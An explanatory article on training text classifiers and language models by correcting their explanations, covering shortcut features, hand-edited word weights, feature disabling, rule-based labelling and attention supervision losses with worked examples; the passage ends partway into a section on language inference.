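# Training models by correcting their explanations: attention supervision, gradient penalties and counterexamples in language and neurosymbolic models

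## What does it mean to teach a model by correcting its explanations?

In explanatory interactive learning, a machine-learning model gives a prediction with an explanation, a person corrects either of them, and further training revises the model to fit the correction. Ordinary supervised training supplies only labels, such as "positive" for a review or "spam" for an email, while a corrected explanation also identifies the parts of the input that should have led to the answer. Researchers have tried this method on images, on text and on neurosymbolic models, in which a neural network turns the input into named concepts and a second part reasons over them. The idea is easiest to see in text, because a person can read an explanation made of words and cross out the wrong ones.

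### A right answer for the wrong reason

A classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative might correctly label "Spielberg made it moving" as positive, but mainly because of the word "Spielberg". Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, found this problem in a simple classifier fitted to sentences from film reviews. Because many of Spielberg's films have had good reviews, his name carried a large positive weight, as did words of real praise such as "enjoyable" and "masterpiece". The name of the martial-arts actor Steven Seagal counted more heavily against a film than the word "failure" did. A feature like this, which predicts the label in the training data but is not a reason for it, is a shortcut, also called a confounder or spurious correlation.

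A label cannot repair the fault, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the classifier adds up one weight per word: 2.0 for "Spielberg", 0.5 for "moving" and 0 for the other two words. The standard logistic formula converts the total of 2.5 into a probability of 0.92 that the review is positive. Training lowers the loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the correct labels. With the usual logarithmic loss, this review contributes −ln 0.92, or about 0.08. A second classifier with a weight of 0 for "Spielberg" and 2.5 for "moving" produces the same total, probability and loss, so the loss on this review does not distinguish the good classifier from the bad one. Training the first classifier on the review again makes the fault slightly worse, because each step raises the weight of every word in the review by the same small amount, including "Spielberg".

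A review that pans a Spielberg film would separate the two classifiers, and a training set with enough such reviews would not contain the shortcut. But the people who collect reviews rarely know in advance which words need balancing.

Ordinary testing does not expose the problem either. Developers usually hold back part of the same collection as test data. This makes the test in-domain, so the name predicts praise there just as it did in training. Out-of-domain data come from a different source or topic. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) uses a collection of argumentative and non-argumentative sentences with both kinds of test. One split uses the same topics, such as the minimum wage, for training and testing, and the other uses different topics. A review of a bad Spielberg film could mislead the film classifier. If "dull" has a weight of −1.5, the classifier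 still labels "Spielberg made it dull" as positive, with a probability of 0.62.

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, used real reviews to measure how large the effect can be. They planted actors' names in a small share of the training texts, Morgan Freeman mostly in positive reviews and Adam Sandler mostly in negative ones. The resulting classifier correctly labelled 75.9% of unaltered reviews. Its accuracy rose to 87.0% when the sentiment associated with a planted name matched the label and fell to 57.4% when it did not. The classifier scored 75.5% on in-domain data, so that test alone would not have revealed the gap of nearly 30 points. They trained only the last layer of the network, so the gap could be larger or smaller if the whole network were trained.

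Anyone who wants to correct a model has to examine the model as well as its training data, because the model may not use every suspicious pattern in the data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) studied a set of sentence pairs used to train models to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. They found ten surface patterns that correlated with the labels. They then had a language model edit the patterns out of the examples while keeping the relation between the sentences, and checked whether a classifier's predictions changed. BERT, a widely used language model, depended on nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa, a close relative trained on the same pairs, depended on six. One pattern that correlated very strongly with the labels affected neither model.

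### Attributions, attention and rationales

An attribution is a score that estimates how much one part of an input influenced the model's prediction. The simplest way to get one is to delete a word and see how the output changes. Deleting "Spielberg" lowers the first toy classifier's probability from 0.92 to 0.62, while deleting "moving" lowers it only to 0.88. LIME, a popular explanation tool, removes many combinations of words, records the prediction for each, and fits a small linear model to the results. The weights of that linear model serve as the attributions.

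Gradients offer a second way to explain a model's output. A gradient measures how fast one quantity changes as another changes slightly. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters, which shows which way to adjust each parameter. For an explanation, researchers instead take the gradient of the output with respect to the input. In the toy classifier, the gradient of the total with respect to each word is the word's weight, 2.0 for "Spielberg" and 0.5 for "moving". Teso, Alkan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, point out that this makes sense only for differentiable models with continuous inputs. Words are not continuous, so for text researchers take the gradient with respect to the list of numbers the network uses to represent each word.

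Many language models also use attention, which mixes information from different words. It gives each word a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to 1, and combines the words' representations in those proportions. If "Spielberg" gets 0.7 and "moving" gets 0.2, the mixture consists mostly of the representation of "Spielberg". Researchers often read these weights as attributions, though a word's weight in one mixing step may not equal its influence on the final answer. Attention supervision trains the weights to match what people marked.

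People mark a rationale, the words in an input that they give as the reason for its label. For the Spielberg sentence, the rationale would be "moving". A dataset can store it as a row of zeros and ones, here 0, 0, 0, 1, as Kamp and colleagues do.

Attributions are plausible when they closely match the rationales people marked, and faithful when they accurately describe what the model used. A recurring difficulty in this subject is that training can make attributions more plausible while hardly changing the model's behaviour. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) planted shortcuts in images and trained classifiers so that their attributions fell on the object. This raised a measure of plausibility by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points.

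### The loop

Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, compared six methods of explanatory interactive learning and fitted them into a single four-step loop.

1. Select: the program picks an example for the person to inspect, at random or by some rule, or the person picks it.
2. Explain: the model makes a prediction, and an explanation method computes attributions for it. The person sees "positive" with "Spielberg" highlighted.
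3. Obtain: the person confirms or corrects the label and the explanation, and the program converts the answer into a form that training can use.
4. Revise: the program adds the correction to the annotated examples and updates the model.

The loop then starts again, and it ends when the budget runs out or the model is good enough.

The selection rule can affect whether a person finds the shortcut. Active learning, an older practice in which a program chooses the examples for a person to label, typically picks those on which the model is least certain. Such a rule would probably pass over "Spielberg made it moving", the sentence that reveals the shortcut, because the toy classifier is 92% sure about it.

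*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) describes three cases that the person may face at the third step. If the prediction and the explanation are both right, the person corrects nothing. If the prediction is wrong, the person supplies the correct label. Teso and Kersting assume that the explanation must then be wrong too, and do not ask the person to correct it. In the last case, which active learning had no way to handle, the model is right for the wrong reasons. The person then leaves the label alone and marks the words that the explanation wrongly presents as relevant.

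The person could also mark the words that should have counted. Friedrich and colleagues distinguish penalising a wrong reason ("ignore Spielberg") from rewarding a right one ("use moving"), and argue that the wrong reason is usually easier to know. A model rewarded for using "moving" can also give that word more weight and still use "Spielberg". Early in training, the explanations may be too poor to be worth correcting. Teso and Kersting warn that poor explanations can draw a person's attention to irrelevant words, and suggest hiding the explanations for the first few rounds.

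### Three routes from a correction to a model

After someone crosses out "Spielberg", the developers still need a way to train the model on that correction. In *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021) found three such methods in the research on language models.

The most direct way to correct a model is to change its parameters by hand. In the toy classifier, a person can set the weight of "Spielberg" to zero, with immediate effect. This works because each weight belongs to one visible word, which is not true of the millions of parameters in a neural network. The edit also teaches the model nothing new. "Moving" still has a weight of 0.5, so the probability for the sentence falls to 0.62, and a review with weaker praise could now be misclassified. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni therefore advise showing people how each change affects the model's overall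 results and letting them undo it.

Changing the training data works with any model. Developers can delete the misleading word from the training texts or add counterexamples, which are new training examples that change the part the model wrongly relied on and keep the label. "Scorsese made it moving" and "Smith made it moving", both labelled positive, would be counterexamples to the Spielberg shortcut. Because the original and the copies all contain the word "moving", retraining on them makes the model rely more on that word. Teso and Kersting use this approach in CAIPI, their version of the loop.

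The third route changes the training objective, the quantity that training tries to make small. Developers add an explanation loss, a term that grows as the model's attributions depart from the human correction:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{exp}}$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss on labels, $L_{\text{exp}}$ is the explanation loss, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the explanation loss. In the version that Hartmann and Sonntag (2022) describe in *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations*, $L_{\text{exp}}$ is the sum over all words of the distance between the human score and the model's score. The model's scores can come from attention, gradients or deleting words.

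A simpler penalty, the squared attribution of each crossed-out word, shows the effect on the two toy classifiers. The one that relies on "Spielberg" gives that word an attribution of 2.0, so its penalty is 4. With $\lambda = 0.1$, its total loss is 0.08 + 0.40 = 0.48. The one that relies on "moving" has no penalty, so its loss stays at 0.08. The label alone could not separate these classifiers, but with the penalty the second has the lower loss. This assumes that the attributions are faithful. If they are not, training can shrink the score for "Spielberg" while the network still uses the name in a way the score misses.

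### Live correction and stored rationales

In the loop, a person reacts to a particular model. Much of the evidence comes from a different arrangement, in which annotators mark rationales once, usually before the model exists, and developers train on the stored marks. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) introduced this arrangement in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*. One of them highlighted the phrases in 1,800 film reviews that would persuade someone to see or avoid the film. They made contrast examples from each review by deleting a highlighted phrase, and they required the classifier to be less confident about the contrast than about the original. Accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2% at the largest training size, but annotation took roughly twice as long.

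Live correction grew out of research on email software. In 2007 Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues, in *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning*, gave 13 students printouts of emails that a program had sorted into folders, with explanations of its choices, and asked for any feedback that might improve the sorting. The students' feedback went well beyond right or wrong and included different weights for words, new features and combinations of features. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2011), in *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification*, built a working email sorter whose users could ask why a message would go to a folder and then edit the explanation, which immediately changed the predictions. They also reported that some users' corrections in earlier experiments had made the predictions worse. In 2018 Teso and Kersting combined this line of work with active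 learning and called the result explanatory interactive learning. A current descendant is CoExplain, presented in *Editable XAI* (2026), which lets users rewrite the model's decision logic directly.

Any number of models can learn from stored rationales. For example, e-SNLI, one of six collections that Kamp and colleagues use, has about 549,000 training examples with highlighted words. But the annotators never saw what a given model got wrong. They highlight "moving" and leave "Spielberg" unmarked, without indicating why. Zaidan and colleagues told their annotators that they need not mark everything, so an unmarked word may be irrelevant or merely skipped. A training method that treats every unmarked word as irrelevant therefore assumes more than the annotators indicated. In live correction, the person explicitly crosses out "Spielberg", but must be present while the model trains. To avoid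 this requirement, researchers often use simulated feedback, in which a program produces the corrections from known answers. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni list 15 studies of correcting language models through explanations, four of which relied on simulation.

### What the methods are for

Hartmann and Sonntag distinguish four aims of this research. The oldest is efficiency, since a model may need fewer examples if each one carries a reason as well as a label. Zaidan and colleagues collected rationales for this purpose. The second is better accuracy on out-of-domain data, where shortcuts stop working. The third is less bias. Wang and Culotta give the example of a filter for abusive comments that learns to treat the names of ethnic groups as signs of abuse, because abuse often targets members of those groups. The fourth is better explanations for the people who read them.

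Improving a model on one aim can make it worse on another. Grunenwald and colleagues also trained their film classifier with invariant risk minimisation, a method that needs no human corrections and penalises reliance on patterns whose strength varies between parts of the training data. Accuracy rose from 57.4% to 67.1% on reviews with a misleading actor's name, but fell from 75.9% to 71.6% on unaltered reviews. A developer who looked only at the unaltered reviews would have kept the classifier that depended on the names.

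## How can people correct a text classifier's words, features and rules?

Much of the early research on correcting explanations used naive Bayes, an old and simple text classifier with one readable weight for each word in each class. To correct models without such readable weights, researchers delete words from the training texts, switch off parts of the network, or turn people's written reasons into rules.

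### Changing word weights by hand

A naive Bayes classifier estimates how likely each word is in each class. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, give the formula as

$$\Pr(w \mid c) = \frac{p_{wc} + F_{wc}}{\sum_x p_{xc} + \sum_x F_{xc}}$$

Here $F_{wc}$ is the number of times word $w$ occurs in the training texts of class $c$, and $p_{wc}$ is a small extra count, usually 1, that keeps the probability of an unseen word above zero. The sums run over all words. To classify a new text, the program takes each class's share of the training texts, multiplies it by the probability in that class of every word in the new text, and picks the class with the largest product.

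Suppose the classes are hockey emails and baseball emails, in equal numbers, and a new message has three informative words. In this example, the probabilities are invented. "Puck" is twice as likely in hockey emails (0.004 against 0.002), "game" is slightly less likely there (0.010 against 0.012), and "hit" is half as likely (0.003 against 0.006). The odds of hockey against baseball are 2 × 5/6 × 1/2, or 5 to 6, so the classifier chooses baseball with a probability of 0.55. A person who knows the two sports would object that "puck" should have been enough to choose hockey.

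Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *No Explainability without Accountability*, applied such an objection with a simple rule. They raised the word's weight by 20% for the class the person named and lowered it by 20% for the other class. If the weight is the word's probability, "puck" moves to 0.0048 for hockey and 0.0016 for baseball, so its ratio rises from 2 to 3. The odds of hockey become 3 × 5/6 × 1/2, or 1.25, and the classifier labels the message hockey with a probability of 0.56. The change needs no retraining, and it multiplies the odds by 1.5 in every other message that contains "puck" once. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni say that the rule gave good results, but that it is unclear why 20% is the right amount.

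Earlier systems used people's words less directly. In 2009 Stumpf and colleagues tried user co-training, in which the words a person names form a second classifier that works alongside the main one. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues gave users control of the weights themselves. Their program, EluciDebug, looks like an email program and shows two bars for each word, one per folder. Dragging a bar upwards increases $p_{wc}$, as if the word had occurred more often in that folder's emails. A fixed increase would matter less as the user labelled more messages, since 6 imaginary occurrences of "puck" outweigh 3 real ones but not 30. EluciDebug therefore keeps the ratio of imaginary to real occurrences constant, so the 6 would grow to 60 as the 3 grew to 30.

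The bars follow a set of principles for explanatory debugging, an early form of the loop of explanation and correction that goes back to *Explanatory Debugging* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2010). The explanation should be truthful and complete without overwhelming the reader. These demands conflict if a classifier uses thousands of words, so EluciDebug simplifies the classifier instead of the explanation. It starts with only the ten most informative words, and the user can see all of them. For corrections, the principles say that users should be able to act on the explanation itself and undo any change, and that the program should always take their feedback into account and show them the effect of each step, however small.

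### Word corrections against labels

Kulesza and colleagues tested EluciDebug on 77 people with little or no programming experience. They had 30 minutes to improve a classifier that sorted messages into hockey and baseball. The messages came from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts to online discussion groups. Each classifier started with five labelled messages per sport, and another 1,185 messages had no label. Forty participants used the full program, while the other 37 saw no explanations and could only label messages.

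On average, EluciDebug users added 34.5 words, removed 8.2, changed 18.3 weights and labelled 47 messages, while the label-only group labelled 182 messages. The researchers scored the classifiers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives that it finds. The EluciDebug users' classifiers ended with an average F1 of 0.85, compared with 0.77 for the label-only group. Each action by an EluciDebug user also improved the classifier about twice as much as an action by a label-only user.

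The comparison put the label-only group at a disadvantage, however, because their classifiers could use only ten words at a time. Kulesza and colleagues later retrained all the classifiers on the participants' labels alone, using every word in the labelled messages. The label-only group's classifiers then scored 0.94. The EluciDebug group's scored 0.87, slightly better than the 0.85 they had reached with word corrections. The corrections therefore worked well for a classifier with a very small vocabulary, but a larger vocabulary and more labels worked better. However, when the researchers compared the two groups after equal numbers of actions, the label-only group never outperformed the EluciDebug group.

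EluciDebug users also understood their classifier better, scoring 15.8 out of 24 on a test of how it made predictions, against 10.4 for the others. But the others could neither see explanations nor name words, so the study cannot show how much each feature helped.

Smith-Renner and colleagues tested the effects of explanations and feedback separately. They showed 180 online workers 20 emails about hockey or baseball and the predictions of a weak naive Bayes classifier trained on only 16 emails. Half the workers also saw the three words that had most influenced each prediction. Some workers gave no feedback, some confirmed or corrected the labels, and some named the three most useful words in each email. The researchers applied the feedback after the sessions. Accuracy rose from 76.5% to 86.2% with the words workers named and to 83.6% with the labels they checked, although naming 60 words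 is more work than checking 20 labels. In a second experiment, a classifier trained on 200 emails started at 94.4% and gained only 1.4 points from words and 0.7 from labels.

Showing the workers the explanations changed these gains by less than 0.2 points, so the improvement came from what they already knew about hockey and baseball. This may be true only for topics with an obvious vocabulary. Few people would guess, without an explanation, that a classifier relies on the name of someone who posts often.

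### Deleting words over several rounds

Names of this kind caused problems for a classifier in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME. The classifier was trained on 20 Newsgroups to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was a type of support vector machine that has no single weight per word, so nobody could correct it by dragging a bar. It correctly labelled 94% of held-out posts but only 57.3% of 1,638 web pages about the two subjects, half on each, which is little better than guessing. LIME showed that it relied on message headers and on the names of frequent posters, such as "Keith".

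The researchers then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to improve this classifier. The workers had no training in machine learning and did not know that the web pages existed. Each worker saw explanations of ten predictions, each listing ten words, and marked the words to delete. The researchers removed those words from the training data and retrained the classifier. Ten workers took part in the first round, producing ten classifiers. Five new workers then corrected each of these, producing 50, and a third round produced 250.

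Accuracy on the web pages rose after every round. For comparison, a classifier trained on posts that the researchers had cleaned with text-matching rules scored 69.0%. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, so a chain of three workers took just under 11 minutes. Later workers repaired much of the damage when the first worker in a chain had chosen badly.

The results also depended on which ten predictions the workers saw. Ribeiro and colleagues compared random examples with a selection method that avoids repetition. Let $W_{ij}$ be the size of word $j$'s weight in the explanation of post $i$. The importance of the word, $I_j$, and the coverage of a set of posts, $c(V)$, are

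$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}, \qquad c(V) = \sum_{j \text{ appears in } V} I_j$$

where a word appears in $V$ if at least one explanation in the set gives it a weight. The program repeatedly adds the post that increases coverage most. If "Keith" has a weight of 1 in nine explanations, its importance is 3. Once the program has chosen one of those nine posts, the other eight gain nothing from containing "Keith", and a post with new words becomes the better choice. Chains of workers who saw this selection deleted 200 words on average, against 157 with random examples, and their classifiers did better on the web pages.

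Correcting a classifier by deleting a word removes that word from every text, including those where it was good evidence. This is safe for "Keith" in a dispute about religion. It would be risky in film reviews for a word like "moving", which is usually praise but occasionally part of a complaint.

### Switching off learned features

A neural network can also combine words into patterns that no list of single words describes. The first part of such a classifier turns a text into numbers, called features, and the last layer weighs them to choose a class. *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) lets people inspect these features and disable the bad ones.

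They used convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors along a text. Theirs had 30 detectors, ten each for phrases of two, three and four words. A detector's strongest response anywhere in the text becomes one feature. FIND collects the phrases that triggered each detector in the training texts and draws them as a word cloud, with larger type for stronger responses. Ten crowd workers then choose the class that the cloud suits, or answer that it could be either. If the majority disagrees with the class that the last layer's weights favour, FIND disables the feature:

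$$\mathbf{p} = \text{softmax}\big((\mathbf{W} \odot \mathbf{Q})\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{f}$ is the list of 30 features, $\mathbf{W}$ contains their weights for each class, and $\mathbf{b}$ contains a constant for each class. Softmax converts the resulting scores into probabilities. $\mathbf{Q}$ is a matrix of ones and zeros that multiplies the weights entry by entry, so a column of zeros removes one feature's effect on the output. The researchers then retrain only the last layer on the original data, so that the remaining features compensate for the removed ones.

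The method can work only if the word clouds accurately show what the features detect. To check this, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues had workers rate the features of networks trained on 500 restaurant reviews. Disabling the ten best-rated features lowered the average F1 over the two classes from 0.732 to 0.676, while disabling the ten worst raised it to 0.743. LSTMs, which read a text word by word, failed the same check. Disabling their middle ten features did more harm than disabling the best ten, which suggests that the word clouds did not describe what those features detected.

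The main experiments concerned gender bias. One classifier labeled short biographies as those of surgeons or nurses, and another detected abusive messages. Two scores measured bias. The first took the false positive rates for texts that mention men and for texts that mention women, and added up how far each was from the overall rate. The second did the same for false negatives. A fair classifier would score zero on both.

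| Task and measure | Original | Crowd's choices | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or nurse: false-positive gap | 0.250 | 0.163 | 0.118 |
| Surgeon or nurse: false-negative gap | 0.338 | 0.149 | 0.085 |
| Surgeon or nurse: average F1 | 0.950 | 0.934 | 0.933 |
| Abusive messages: false-positive gap | 0.232 | 0.303 | 0.205 |
| Abusive messages: false-negative gap | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.184 |
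| Abusive messages: average F1 | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.743 |

The crowd's choices roughly halved one of the gaps for surgeons and nurses, but they increased the bias of the abuse detector. Many of its features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women. Workers correctly judged these phrases abusive, so the features stayed. With 12 other features disabled, the last layer probably relied more on the mixed ones. A single annotator then applied a stricter rule and disabled every feature whose main phrases contained any word for men or women. This reduced the bias in both tasks, but the abuse detector lost 18 of its 30 features and four points of F1.

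Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni later wrote that FIND repairs obvious faults well, such as gender bias in abuse detection, but repairs subtle ones less well, such as a shift between types of product. However, FIND repaired the abuse detector well only under the stricter rule. Two tests on out-of-domain data show the contrast between obvious and subtle faults more clearly.

One test reused the posts and web pages about religion. The workers disabled about 14 of the 30 features, many of which responded to people's names. Average F1 rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on the web pages but fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on held-out posts. In the other test, the network learned to recognise positive clothing reviews and was tested on music reviews. The workers disabled six features, including one that responded to phrases like "my 3 year old", which often appear in happy reviews of children's clothes. F1 on the music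 reviews rose only from 0.695 to 0.701. The workers had found real shortcuts, but the network did not depend on them much, because most of its features already detected words of praise or complaint.

FIND is also hard to apply to larger networks. Having ten workers judge each of 30 features takes 300 judgements, while the 768 features before the last layer of BERT's standard version would take 7,680. And when a feature responds to both a useful pattern and a harmful one, as many did in the abuse detector, people can only keep both or remove both.

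### Turning written reasons into rules

People can mark a word or a feature to show that it matters, but not how. Writing a sentence also lets them state a relation, such as one word coming directly before another, or supply knowledge that is not in the text. Converting the sentence into something a training program can use is difficult.

Hartmann and Sonntag describe the usual solution. A program called a semantic parser translates the written explanation into a labelling function, a small logical test that returns 1 if the explanation applies to a text and 0 if it does not. Imagine that someone labels "Spielberg made it moving" as positive and writes: "because 'moving' comes right after 'made it'". The parser would produce

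$$\lambda(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \text{ contains "made it" directly followed by "moving"} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The developers run this test on many unlabelled reviews, label every match as positive, and add the matches to the training data. One sentence can thus label hundreds of reviews, among them "Scorsese made it moving". It would also wrongly label "Nobody could have made it moving" as positive. The labels are called noisy because of such errors, which some methods reduce by combining the outputs of many functions. Other methods loosen the matching so that a rule also applies to texts with slightly different wording. Hartmann and Sonntag cite 2018 work by Hancock and colleagues as evidence that a simple parser built from hand-written rules gives decent results.

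Labelling functions of this kind teach a model new examples without correcting its explanations. Yao and colleagues (2021), whose method Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe, used written reasons to correct the explanations as well. People looked at cases a language model had got wrong and wrote down how they would reason about them. In one case, someone wrote that a hate speech detector should give higher attributions to the word "dumb" and the hateful word directly after it, and a higher interaction score to the pair. An interaction score measures the effect two words have together beyond the sum of their separate effects. If one word alone raises the detector's output by 1, the other alone raises it by 2, and the pair raises it by 5, their interaction score is 2.

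A parsed reason of this kind has a condition that determines which texts it applies to and an instruction to raise or lower particular scores. Yao and colleagues used BERT and RoBERTa, and added an explanation loss that pushes the model's scores in the stated direction. The two surveys list their method among those that reduce bias and adapt a model to a new kind of text with little labelled data. Writing these reasons takes more expertise than crossing out a word, because people must think in terms of attributions and interactions.

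When people explain a decision, they usually mean their reason to apply only to similar cases. Dix, Turchi and colleagues (2025), in *Talking Back*, give the example of a selection panel that prefers one candidate for a doctorate and many publications, and on another day prefers a different candidate for industry experience and large grants. Both reasons are sincere, but they can conflict if treated as general rules. The paper suggests that a program could show the person a similar case with a different outcome and prompt them to explain the difference. The answer would show where a rule should stop applying. Dix and colleagues also propose that people explain their decisions to large language models in ordinary prose, so they would not need the restricted language a parser requires. Developers would still have to work out how a model should learn from such comments.

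### When good local fixes make a worse model

Every correction in this section can fix the prediction a user is looking at and break others the user cannot see. Suppose a classifier wrongly labels "The ending was hardly moving" as positive, and the user corrects this by setting the weight of "moving" to zero. Suppose also that the collection has 100 reviews containing the word, of which 90 are positive and 10 are complaints like this one. If 30 of the positive reviews contain no other praise, the change fixes at most 10 predictions and breaks 30. A user who makes several such changes, each sensible in its own case, can end up with a worse classifier than at the start. In a 2019 study of how people choose words for sentiment classifiers, Wu, Weld and Heer called this a local decision pitfall.

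Feedback on the whole model can still do harm. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues designed FIND partly to avoid local decisions, yet workers who judged each feature sensibly on its own made the abuse detector more biased. In the study by Smith-Renner and colleagues, local corrections improved the weak classifier by almost ten points on average, even though workers chose words one email at a time without seeing any effect of their choices.

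The usual remedy is to show the overall effect of a change immediately. When a user types a word into EluciDebug, the program shows how many messages contain it before the user decides to add it. After each change, green and red arrows mark rises and falls in the number of correctly classified messages in each folder and in the confidence of each prediction. A grey background marks messages that have just switched folders, and the user can undo any number of steps. In the film review example, the user would see about 40 predictions change at once and could undo the correction. Kulesza and colleagues did not test these displays separately from the rest of the program, so their study does not show how much harm the displays prevent.

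A live display of accuracy can also mislead, as any in-domain test can. When Ribeiro and colleagues cleaned their training posts by hand, accuracy on the web pages rose by almost 12 points, but accuracy on held-out newsgroup posts fell from 94.0% to 88.6%. A display based on those posts would have encouraged users to restore the names they had just deleted. The display therefore also needs to include some out-of-domain texts.

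## How is a model's attention trained to match human highlights?

A model like BERT has too many features for people to judge one by one. With attention supervision, people only need to highlight words, because each attention weight belongs to a particular word.

### How attention reaches the words

BERT splits a text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and adds an artificial token at the start. The tokens pass through 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads. Each head computes its own weights, so different heads can draw on different words. The network then predicts the label from the artificial token's final representation, which serves as a summary of the text.

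In each head, the network converts the summary token's representation into a list of numbers called a query, and every token's representation into a list called a key. The weight of token $i$ is

$$a_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $q$ is the query, $k_i$ is the token's key and $d$ is the number of entries in each list. The product $q \cdot k_i$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The exponentials make every score positive, and dividing by their total makes the weights add up to 1.

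Suppose one head gives the words of "Spielberg made it moving" the scores 2.64, 0, 0 and 1.39, ignoring the artificial tokens. The exponentials are 14, 1, 1 and 4, which add up to 20, so the weights are 0.70, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.20. The head also computes a third list for each token, called a value. It averages the values using these weights and passes the result to the summary token.

### From a highlight to a target

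If a person highlights "moving", the target for the four weights is 0, 0, 0, 1. In attention supervision, the explanation loss takes the form of an attention loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{att}}, \qquad L_{\text{att}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i - r_i)^2$$

Here $r_i$ is the target for word $i$ and $n$ is the number of words. This version uses the mean squared error, which in the example is (0.49 + 0.0025 + 0.0025 + 0.64)/4, or about 0.28. With the earlier label loss of 0.08 and $\lambda = 1$, the total loss is 0.36. Most of it comes from the attention to "Spielberg" and the lack of attention to "moving", so training adjusts the queries and keys to correct both.

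Attention weights add up to 1, so they cannot match a mask that marks more than one word. If the person marks "made it moving", the mask is 0, 1, 1, 1. The closest possible attention is 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, which still has an error of 0.33. This is higher than the error in the first example, where most of the attention fell on the wrong word.

Dividing the mask by its total makes the target 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, so a perfect match has an error of zero. Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, scale their targets this way. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, leave the mask as zeros and ones. The same attention weights minimise both versions, so training can work with either, but the unscaled loss does not show how close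 the match is.

When several people highlight the same text, developers must also combine their marks. Eilertsen and colleagues keep a word if at least half of the people who highlighted that text marked it. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *HateXplain*, average the marks instead, so a word that one person in three marked gets ⅓. They then apply the exponential formula that turns scores into attention weights. On its own, this formula would give unmarked words much of the weight. Marks of 0, 0, 0, 1 would become 0.17, 0.17, 0.17, 0.48, and in a post of 23 words with 5 marked, the unmarked words would receive 57% of the total. Mathew and colleagues sharpen the target with a setting called the temperature. For example, multiplying the marks by 5 first would raise the marked word's target from 0.48 to 0.98.

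### Squared error, cross-entropy and divergence

Cross-entropy is another common distance. For a target that adds up to 1, it is

$$L_{\text{att}} = -\sum_i r_i \ln a_i$$

In the running example, this distance is −ln 0.20, or 1.61. Only marked words contribute to the sum, but raising their weights lowers the weights of the other words. Mathew and colleagues use this distance, as does *X-MuTeST* (2026) for hate speech in Hindi, Telugu and English.

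Kullback–Leibler divergence replaces $-\ln a_i$ with $\ln(r_i/a_i)$. The difference between the two losses depends only on the target, which training cannot change, so both have the same gradient. *Beyond Topical Similarity* (2026) uses the divergence to train a search model to attend to the passages that people marked as evidence.

When a head almost ignores a marked word, squared error corrects it much more weakly than cross-entropy does, even though such words most need correction. Suppose the weights are 0.89, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.01, with the last on the marked word "moving". The cross-entropy rises from 1.61 to 4.61, and it would grow without limit as the weight of "moving" approached zero. The mean squared error rises only from 0.28 to 0.44. The gradients differ even more. With respect to the score of "moving", the slope is 0.99 for cross-entropy and 0.009 for squared error. The weaker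 correction may sometimes be an advantage, because a strong one could disturb what the network learned in earlier training.

Kamp and colleagues used binary cross-entropy, which treats each word as a separate yes-or-no prediction. As with the unscaled mask, the model's attention cannot match the target exactly when people mark several words.

Experiments have not settled which distance is best. Stacey and colleagues found that squared error worked better than divergence. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, trained hate speech classifiers with both and measured how well the attention predicted which words people had marked. Divergence had the higher F1 score on English posts (0.681, against 0.651 for squared error), but squared error had the higher score on Portuguese comments (0.745, against 0.655). However, the versions also differed in how they represented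 disagreement between annotators, and each result came from a single random seed.

The values of $\lambda$ in different papers are not directly comparable. Stacey and colleagues add up the squared errors and set $\lambda$ to 1, while Eilertsen and colleagues average them and set it to 10. In a text of 20 tokens, the average is one twentieth of the sum, so a weight of 10 on the average equals a weight of 0.5 on the sum.

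### Highlights and written explanations in language inference

Stacey and colleagues worked on natural language inference, the task of judging how one sentence relates to another. Annotators of the e-SNLI dataset highlighted words and wrote explanations. For the pair "Wet brown dog swims towards camera" and "A dog is sleeping in his bed", an annotator wrote that a dog cannot be sleeping while he swims.

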